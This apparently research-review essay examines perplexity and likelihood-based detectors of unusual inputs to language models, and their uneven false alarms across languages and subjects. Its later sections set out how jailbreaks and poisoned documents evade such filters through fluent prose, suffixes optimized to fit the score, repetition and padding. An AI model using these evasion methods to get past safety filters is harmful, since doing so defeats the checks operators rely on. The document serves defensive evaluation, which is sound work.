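Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and is tossed 100 times. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads, with a surprisal of 15.2 bits. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails has a surprisal of 46.9 bits, which makes it about 3.5 billion times less probable. But there are 17 trillion such sequences, and together they come up 13% of the time, while 100 heads comes up about once in 38,000 attempts. Anyone who saw 100 heads would suspect a different coin, yet a detector that flags only high surprisal would give this sequence the most normal score possible.

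The entropy of a source, H, is the surprisal it produces on average, which is 0.469 bits per toss for this coin. The typical set contains the sequences whose surprisal per symbol is close to the entropy. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) gives the definition in bits, where N is the length of the sequence and ε is a small margin:

H − ε ≤ −(1/N) log₂ P(x) ≤ H + ε

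A long enough sequence from the source almost always falls in this set, so a typicality test flags any sequence outside it, whether the surprisal is too high or too low. With ε = 0.2 bits per toss, the test passes sequences with 4 to 16 tails. It flags 100 heads, along with about 2.8% of normal sequences.

Unlike coin flips, the tokens a language model generates depend on the tokens before them. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved a similar result for this case in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*. As a model generates a longer text, the average surprisal per token approaches the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions in that text. One pass through the model gives both averages. If each token's surprisal has a standard deviation of at most 3 bits, Chebyshev's inequality implies that the two averages for a 900-token text generated by the model have at most a 1% chance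 of differing by more than 1 bit.

This theorem applies to text that the model generates. People don't write by sampling from a language model, so an operator would have to estimate the normal range from real prompts. The test also checks only one number, so ninety heads followed by ten tails pass it even though the order doesn't look random.

### The likelihood paradox

Researchers first noticed this problem in image models. Glow, an image model trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images. Yet the images it generated never looked like house numbers. This became known as the likelihood paradox.

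Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, tried a two-sided test that flags a batch of images if its average surprisal is much higher or lower than the training set's average. They set the threshold by repeatedly resampling normal images held out from training. The test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of normal batches.

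The likelihood test failed when normal and unusual images had similar likelihoods. On CIFAR-100, which has more categories of similar photographs, the test flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each. A model trained on celebrity faces gave faces and CIFAR photographs almost the same likelihoods, so no threshold could separate them.

A chatbot operator usually has to judge one prompt at a time, which is harder than judging a batch. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) observed that no typicality test yet worked in general for single inputs. A long prompt helps somewhat because the test can average over many tokens. But those tokens share an author and a topic, so their deviations from normal probably don't cancel as well as those of separate images.

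*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) explains the paradox with a standard formula. If inputs come from a source Q, their average surprisal under a model P is

H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P)

The first term is the source's entropy, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model matches the source. For the biased coin and a perfect model of it, the sum is 0.469 + 0 bits per toss. A two-headed coin gives 0 + 0.152 under the same model. Its total is lower, despite the mismatch, because it is completely predictable. Images of house numbers can likewise have a lower total than images of animals and vehicles because they are simpler.

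Entropy can determine whether a detector catches even pure noise. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) tested Glow on images of random noise, using likelihood alone. The AUROC approached 1 as the noise became stronger and its entropy rose, though neither weak nor strong noise looks like a photograph.

### Repetition, style and topic

Repetitive text has low entropy too. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on a set of sentence pairs and used its perplexity to detect altered pairs. One test added "and true is true" five times, and the AUROC was 0.196, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. In another, the two sentences in each pair were nearly identical, but one contained a word and the other its opposite. The AUROC was 0.045, which means that perplexity ranked the unusual pair as more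 normal in about 95% of comparisons.

Repeating a phrase can lower a text's perplexity because perplexity depends on the average number of bits per token. Suppose a 20-token text averages 5 bits per token, and someone adds a four-token phrase five times. The first copy might add 6 bits per token and the others only 0.3, because the model can predict them. The average then falls from 5 bits per token to 3.2, even though the total rises from 100 bits to 129. A two-sided test could catch such text if the average fell below the normal range.

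Arora and colleagues also compared perplexity with the confidence of a classifier trained on the normal texts. They distinguished two ways text can differ from the training data. In a background shift, the style or domain changes, as when restaurant reviews replace film reviews. In a semantic shift, the features that determine the right label change, as when news stories belong to categories the classifier has never seen. The table shows some of the AUROCs.

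| Normal text | Unusual text | Shift | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Full film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| Encyclopedia entries, four categories | Entries in other categories | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| News, five categories | News in other categories | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
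| Full film reviews | The same reviews, edited to reverse the opinion | Semantic | 0.535 | 0.637 |

Perplexity did better than classifier confidence on 11 of the 12 background shifts between ordinary datasets, but worse on both semantic shifts. A harmful request in everyday English resembles a semantic shift because its meaning is unusual but its style is not. This fits the earlier finding by Mura and colleagues that nearly all plain harmful requests passed a perplexity filter.

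Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, found further evidence that perplexity mostly measures how familiar the wording is. They altered true and false statements, for example by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them, and counted how often the six-token sequences in each version occurred in the training data of OLMo, an open model. The logarithm of these counts had a correlation of −0.69 with average perplexity. Negating the statements reversed their truth but left the average perplexity unchanged.

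Likelihood can even make inputs from a new source look more normal than inputs from the training source. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a model to summarize BBC articles and used the perplexity of its summaries to detect other kinds of input. The AUROC was 0.909 for stories from the forum Reddit, but 0.424 for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, because the model's summaries of these articles tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. Part of the explanation may be that the model sometimes summarized a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that is easy to predict.

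Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, repeated the summarization test and got almost the same AUROC for CNN and the Daily Mail, 0.417. For translation, however, they found 0.913 for both film subtitles and texts about computing, where Ren and colleagues had reported 0.359 and 0.343. Both groups trained the same type of model on the same English–French data, but one trained for 2 million steps and the other for 100,000. How well perplexity detects unusual text can therefore differ greatly between very similar models.

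### Comparing two models

One remedy is to score a text by the ratio of its probabilities under two models. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use a general base model and a copy fine-tuned on normal texts:

log₂ (P_base(x) / P_tuned(x)) = tuned surprisal − base surprisal

A high value means fine-tuning has made the text less probable, which suggests it is unlike the normal texts. Anything that lowers a text's probability equally under both models, such as its length or a rare name, cancels out. The table uses invented numbers for an assistant that handles legal documents.

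| Text | Base surprisal, bits | Tuned surprisal, bits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract clause | 300 | 240 | −60 |
| Contract clause with unusual names | 400 | 335 | −65 |
| Recipe | 250 | 260 | +10 |
| Misspelled spam | 500 | 480 | −20 |

The tuned model's surprisal alone would rank the clause with unusual names as stranger than the recipe, but the difference ranks the recipe far above both clauses.

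In theory, the best possible score is the ratio of a text's probability under the source of unusual inputs to its probability under the source of normal ones. Nobody knows the first probability, so a detector has to assume something about it. Zhang and colleagues point out that using likelihood alone amounts to assuming that unusual inputs are uniformly distributed, like random strings. This assumption fits many adversarial suffixes, which may be why perplexity filters catch them so well, but it poorly describes ordinary text on the wrong subject, whose distribution the base model approximates better.

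The next table compares the two scores with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. None of these tests used unusual texts for fine-tuning.

| Normal text | Unusual text | AUROC, likelihood alone | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | Requests outside its scope | 0.821 | 0.917 |
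| Emails from the company Enron | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The first row looks like an extreme case of the paradox because newsgroup posts are much longer than single sentences, and longer texts have lower total probabilities. Length can't explain the paradox for images, which has a more complicated cause, because all images in a dataset are the same size. A detector based on P(x) can avoid the effect of length by dividing the surprisal by the number of bytes.

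The ratio did worse on spam text messages. Zhang and colleagues explain that these often contain misspellings meant to evade filters, which violates the assumption that unusual inputs are natural language. Both models assign the misspellings low probability, so the ratio cancels a signal that likelihood alone would have preserved. In the invented example, a threshold of zero flags the recipe but passes the spam, even though the spam has the highest surprisal in the table. When Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the second model on examples of spam, the ratio's AUROC rose to 1.000.

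The ratio also worked poorly on short questions. With a model specialized in mathematics, it had an AUROC of only 0.13 for telling general yes-or-no questions from math problems. Computing the ratio for the model's answer instead of the question raised the AUROC to 0.61.

Exact string probabilities would probably change the ratio very little. Summing over all tokenizations lowers each model's score only by the gap between the total bits along the canonical path and the string surprisal. If the two models share a tokenizer, much of this correction may cancel, though none of these studies measured it. A more serious obstacle for a general chatbot is that the method needs a definite set of normal texts for fine-tuning, and normal requests can be about almost anything.

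### Perplexity against internal representations

Hofmann and colleagues tested perplexity as a detector of unusual text with Pythia-160M, a small model trained on the Pile, a broad collection of English text. They compared it with their own method, AP-OOD, which uses the vectors the model computes for each token. Older methods average these vectors over the whole text, which can hide a few odd tokens. AP-OOD learns which tokens to emphasize and measures how far the result is from that of normal text.

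The last two columns show the share of unusual texts that each method missed with a threshold that passed 95% of normal texts.

| Unusual text | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, AP-OOD | Missed, perplexity | Missed, AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company annual reports | 0.483 | 0.681 | 87% | 91% |
| Posts from the forum 4chan | 0.651 | 0.880 | 73% | 88% |
| Clinical records | 0.859 | 0.864 | 65% | 57% |
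| Articles on long COVID | 0.895 | 0.918 | 69% | 40% |
| Twitter posts | 0.992 | 0.991 | 3% | 2% |
| Mean | 0.776 | 0.867 | 59% | 56% |

Perplexity was nearly perfect on Twitter posts and slightly worse than guessing on annual reports. These reports are full of standard phrases, which may make them predictable even to a model that has seen few such reports. AP-OOD had a clearly higher mean AUROC, but much of that advantage disappeared at the 95% threshold, where it missed more of the annual reports and 4chan posts than perplexity did. Three older methods based on internal vectors had mean AUROCs of only 0.65 to 0.69, so using internal representations doesn't guarantee a better detector.

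### Who gets flagged by mistake

False alarms are more common for some subjects than others. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured the perplexity of unaltered passages with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Passages from a general question-answering dataset averaged 13.3, and financial passages averaged 20.1 with a standard deviation of 13.9. A threshold set using general passages could therefore flag many harmless questions about finance.

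The differences between languages can be larger. In the earlier measurements by Chirkova and colleagues, the multilingual model BLOOM averaged 0.80 bits per character on French and 1.24 on Basque. If messages in each language followed a bell curve around its average with a standard deviation of 0.15 (an invented figure), a threshold that flagged 1% of French messages would flag about 73% of Basque ones. Using exact string probabilities would lower the Basque share only to about 70%, because it removes 1.3% of the bits for Basque.

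An overall false positive rate can hide this problem. If 1% of messages were in Basque and the rest were in French, the detector in this example would flag only 1.7% of all messages, but 42% of the false alarms would be on Basque messages. None of these studies reports false positive rates by language, so the real size of the disparity is unknown.

Code can have unusually low or unusually high likelihood. When Alon and Kamfonas tested a perplexity filter with GPT-2, some harmless code got very high perplexity scores. Under BLOOM, however, C++ averaged only 0.61 bits per character, less than French. A lower limit on perplexity, added to catch repetitive text, might also flag ordinary code, standard contracts and software licenses.

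Names and technical terms affect likelihood most in short messages. Summing over all tokenizations can raise the probability of a badly split term, but an unfamiliar surname is hard to predict however it is split, so most of its surprisal would remain.

Separate thresholds for each language would reduce the disparity, but each requires a large sample of harmless prompts. Such samples are hardest to collect in the languages where the model has the least training data, which are often the ones that most need a separate threshold.

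## How do attacks escape likelihood-based detectors?

The misleading scores discussed so far mostly arise by accident, when a text is repetitive or in a language the model knows poorly, but an attacker can also produce them on purpose. Some attacks are ordinary prose, so their likelihood scores look normal. In others, the attacker tunes the text to the detector's score or adds predictable text that lowers the average. Attacks can also go unnoticed when the scores of harmless documents vary widely.

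### Ordinary prose

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of six defenses that screen or alter a prompt before the model answers it. They collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord. Nobody had optimized the prompts against a particular defense. The researchers tested the prompts on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, they wrote down how each defense should fail if its assumptions didn't hold.

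The perplexity filter used a ten-token window. Testing it at five thresholds with 100 prompts and six models gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, although 346 were successful jailbreaks.

The records contain only 100 distinct prompts, so a filter that caught 3% of such prompts would still have about a 5% chance of catching none. If the strictest threshold flags nothing, the other four can't either, so they add no evidence. One model, IBM's Granite 4.1, accounts for 260 of the 346 jailbreaks. The audit also didn't measure how many harmless prompts each threshold would flag, so it is unclear how strict the thresholds were.

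Pratap and colleagues attribute the result to how the filter was deployed rather than how it was designed. They say it works on unreadable suffixes, the class of attack it was built for, but has no signal to use on fluent prompts. This agrees with the original tests by Alon and Kamfonas, whose classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks.

The other defenses did little better. Without any defense, an average of 13.3% of the attacks succeeded. With the five defenses designed for single prompts, including the perplexity filter, the average ranged from 10.7% to 16.0%. One of these, which makes random character changes to several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on the replies, raised the success rate against Microsoft's Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. The sixth defense, which keeps a running total of suspicion over a conversation, flagged only 12% of the conversations that ended in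 a jailbreak and 15% of those that didn't.

Fluent attacks also escape in other settings. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) studied web documents rewritten so that AI search engines would favor them. A GPT-2 perplexity filter, with its threshold set on 120 harmless documents, flagged 15 of the 616 attack documents. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), the researchers expected the attack to have high perplexity because it included harmful text that the target model would be unlikely to write itself, but perplexity detected the attack with an AUROC of only 0.61.

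Exact string probabilities would not catch these attacks. Summing over all tokenizations can only raise a prompt's probability, which lowers its score. Any prompt that passes a filter on the standard score would therefore also pass at the same threshold on the exact score. A lower threshold would help only if the sum lowered the scores of harmless prompts more than those of attacks, but for fluent English both changes are tiny. The sum corrects only the error from scoring a single tokenization, and a role-play scenario in everyday words is a probable string with almost no such error.

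The other adjustments don't help much either. Fluent English has roughly the same number of bytes per token whatever the request, so bits per byte would rank these prompts much as perplexity does. The audit already used windows, but these prompts have no odd passage to isolate. A two-sided test might work slightly better, because Pratap and colleagues report that the attacks scored at or below the normal range. Some may score low because they circulate so widely that the scoring model saw them in training. But flagging low scores would also flag contracts and other standard text, and an operator could recognize widely copied prompts more reliably by comparing them with a list of known ones.

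### Text fitted to the score

An attacker who knows the detector can search for a prompt that both works and gets a normal score. This was difficult in 2023, when Jain and colleagues changed the objective of the GCG optimizer to also favor low perplexity. Nearly all the resulting prompts could pass a filter on the whole prompt, but only about 20% passed the windowed filter. At that point, the attack succeeded about as often as the plain harmful request. They noted that an image optimizer would be expected to meet both goals easily because it can change pixel values continuously, whereas a text optimizer has to replace whole tokens.

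In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) avoided having to define harm by counting a reply as unsafe if it contained the word "purple". They trained three models not to write the word and then tested additional defenses. A perplexity filter separated ordinary suffix attacks from natural prompts perfectly, so none of these attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted the attacks to the filter, the defense held in only 0%, 6.7% and 24.2% of cases, depending on the model. Almost all the adapted prompts had lower perplexity than any natural prompt.

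These attacks lowered the prompt's perplexity by adding highly predictable text, but left the suffix as improbable as before. Kim and colleagues tested only the perplexity of the whole prompt, so their conclusion that no classifier based on perplexity and length could stop these attacks is too strong. A window that covered just the suffix would still have high perplexity. A two-sided test on the whole prompt would also flag prompts with lower perplexity than any natural one, although an attacker could respond by adding less of the predictable text.

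*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (final version 2025) reports a harder test. Boreiko and colleagues adapted five attacks to their bigram filter, which checks every eight-token window. Without adaptation, the filter stopped nearly all attacks by the two strongest methods, GCG and a random search over suffixes. They tested the adapted random search on Llama 2 7B with 50 harmful requests, against their own filter and two that use the model's perplexity. Each filter's threshold let through 99.9% of a set of ordinary instructions.

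| Filter | Successful attacks | Computation per attack, relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1 |
| Bigram model, windows | 62% | 1.5 |
| Llama 2's perplexity, windows | 62% | 6.8 |
| Llama 2's perplexity, whole prompt | 62% | 6.8 |

The last row reuses the attacks adapted to the windowed filter, all of which also passed the whole-prompt filter. Windows therefore work well against dilution, but they don't stop an attacker who adapts the suffix itself. Llama 2 7B was also one of the more resistant models. On a larger set of 300 requests and ten models, adapting to the bigram filter lowered the random search's average success rate only from 89% to 82%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 97% to 96%.

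*Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) found something similar for routers, programs that send each query to a cheap or an expensive model. The attack adds a string to the query that makes the router select the expensive model. For one router, a perplexity threshold of 55 caught 97% of the altered queries with a false positive rate of 3%. Optimizing the string to reach a chosen perplexity as well barely changed the attack's success rate. An attacker who can choose the perplexity can place it in the middle of the normal range, so a two-sided test would add little protection.

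Adaptive attacks can also evade detectors that use other signals. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that such attacks reduced the true positive rates of existing jailbreak detectors to nearly zero.

A filter based on exact string probability would not make adaptation harder. An attacker who adapts a prompt to meet a limit on the canonical score knows that it will also meet the same limit on the exact score. The operator would have to compute the full sum for incoming prompts, while the attacker would need only one ordinary pass per candidate. Adaptation would be no harder against the bigram filter either, where the exact sum takes little computation.

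A filter that uses bits per byte could catch prompts that reach a low perplexity through many short, predictable tokens. But an attacker who knows the filter uses this score can optimize for it instead.

### Repetition and padding

An attacker can also use repetition to lower perplexity. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured an average GPT-2 perplexity of 46.6 for clean financial documents and 154.1 for malicious ones. After a single repetition, the average for the malicious documents fell to 14.4.

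At these averages, the repetition would raise the total for a typical 100-token malicious document only from 727 bits to 770, while lowering the average from 7.27 bits per token to 3.85.

Exact string probabilities would not fix this, because the error comes from dividing by a longer length and has little to do with tokenization. The repetition also doubles the number of bytes, so bits per byte falls by the same proportion as bits per token.

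Scoring each window of text separately works much better, because the first copy still averages 7.27 bits per token, compared with 5.54 for the clean documents. A filter that uses the highest window score can detect the repeated text about as well as it could the original. It can also detect padded text about as well, as long as the windows are short enough to fit inside the unusual passage.

A two-sided test might also flag a perplexity of 14.4, depending on how many clean documents score that low. It would be less reliable against padding in general, since the right mixture of predictable and unpredictable text can have a normal perplexity. A program can detect exact repetition by searching for duplicated passages, without running a language model.

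### Attacks within the natural range

An attack can also escape detection despite raising a document's perplexity, if perplexity already varies more than that among harmless documents. *"Someone Hid It"* (2026) altered documents in collections of about 50,000 to change how a search system ranked them. The attack raised the perplexity of every document it altered, but none exceeded the highest score in the original collection, and most stayed below the 100th highest. Removing the 100 documents with the highest perplexity, about 0.2% of the collection, could therefore still miss most of the attacks.

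*Beyond Explicit Refusals* tested planted documents that cause an assistant with a search function to give vague, unhelpful answers. The documents are fluent and relevant to the question. With perplexity as the score, the AUROC depended heavily on the subject:

| Question set | AUROC | AUROC if low perplexity counts as suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| General questions (NQ) | 0.548 | 0.452 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.760 | 0.240 |
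| Financial questions (FiQA) | 0.197 | 0.803 |

The last column follows from the one before it, because reversing a score turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. Flagging low perplexity would work fairly well for finance but badly for the multi-fact questions, so an operator would need to know the subject before choosing whether to flag low or high perplexity.

A two-sided test would avoid that choice, but it needs a usable lower limit. The financial passages have a mean perplexity of 20.1 and a standard deviation of 13.9, so a limit two standard deviations below the mean would be −7.7. Perplexity is never below 1, so such a test could not flag any document for being too predictable. The limit could instead be based on the lowest few percent of harmless documents, but the test would then catch only attacks that score lower than most of those documents.

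Exact string probabilities would reduce the variation in perplexity only slightly, because most of it comes from differences in subject and style, which remain after summing over tokenizations. If the sum removed 2% of the bits, about the largest average gap measured on ordinary text, a perplexity of 20.1 would fall to 18.9, a small change compared with a standard deviation of 13.9. Using bits per byte would remove some differences caused by token length, but financial writing would still differ from encyclopedia articles. Scoring windows of text separately might help when an attacker changes a few words in an existing document, but a document that is fluent throughout has no unusual passage to isolate.

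Comparing a document with an earlier version of itself is more promising. In *"Someone Hid It"*, every altered document had a higher perplexity than its original, and comparing the two would remove most of the natural variation between documents. The operator needs a trusted earlier copy, so this can't help with newly planted documents. Honest edits can also raise perplexity, so the comparison would be better for selecting changes to review than for rejecting them.

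### Does a filter still raise the attacker's costs?

Defenders can reply that a filter is useful if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs, even if the filter can still be beaten. Jain and colleagues proposed measuring an attacker's strength by the number of times the attack has to run the model. By that measure, attacks on language models needed five to six orders of magnitude more runs than attacks on image classifiers. Boreiko and colleagues object that a filter based on a large model's perplexity can create a false sense of security. It may look strong in tests only because the researchers lacked the computing power to search long enough for an attack that passes.

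The filters caused a modest increase in the time needed for an attack. On hardware that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, the median attack on Llama 2 7B would take about 6 minutes without a filter, 9 minutes with the bigram filter and 39 minutes with a windowed filter based on the model's own perplexity. The extra time could discourage someone who needs a new attack for every request, but it matters little to an attacker who can reuse a successful prompt. Boreiko and colleagues also found that attacks adapted to their filter still worked on most of the other models they tried, even when adapted to stricter thresholds.

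Narrowing the choice of attacks may matter more than the extra computation. The filter works almost perfectly against people who copy published suffixes without adapting them. Attacks designed to be fluent were much weaker in the same study. Rewriting the request with another language model succeeded 13% of the time across the ten models, compared with 82% for the adapted random search. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, four of the six models, with no defense added, refused all 100 fluent prompts. If a model already resists fluent attacks, blocking the unreadable ones removes much of the remaining risk from unsophisticated attackers.

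This benefit shrinks as attackers find fluent suffixes with little compute. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) describes suffixes with a median perplexity of 23, at least a thousand times lower than that of GCG suffixes. Against a perplexity filter combined with Llama Guard 3, which checked the model's replies, GCG attacks succeeded at most 1.0% of the time, while the new suffixes succeeded about 17% of the time. The perplexity filter caught most of the blocked GCG attacks, while the check on replies caught most of the blocked fluent ones.

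An operator can lower the attacker's success rate further by making the filter stricter. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the bigram threshold so that the filter passed only 95% of natural text, the adapted random search rarely exceeded a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B. If the filter also rejected 5% of harmless prompts, it would flag about 50,000 in every million.

False alarms would be much more common in some languages than in others. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 benchmark requests, without any attack text, and ran them through the more lenient filter, which passes 99.9% of natural text. It flagged 0.3% of the English originals, 29% of the German translations, 52% of the Polish and 69% of the Finnish. It flagged none of the Chinese or Korean translations, perhaps because the Llama 2 tokenizer splits many of their characters into bytes, and the same pairs of bytes recur often.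 A stricter threshold would not lower these rates, so a multilingual service would have to reject or recheck most harmless Finnish prompts to make attacks in English somewhat harder.
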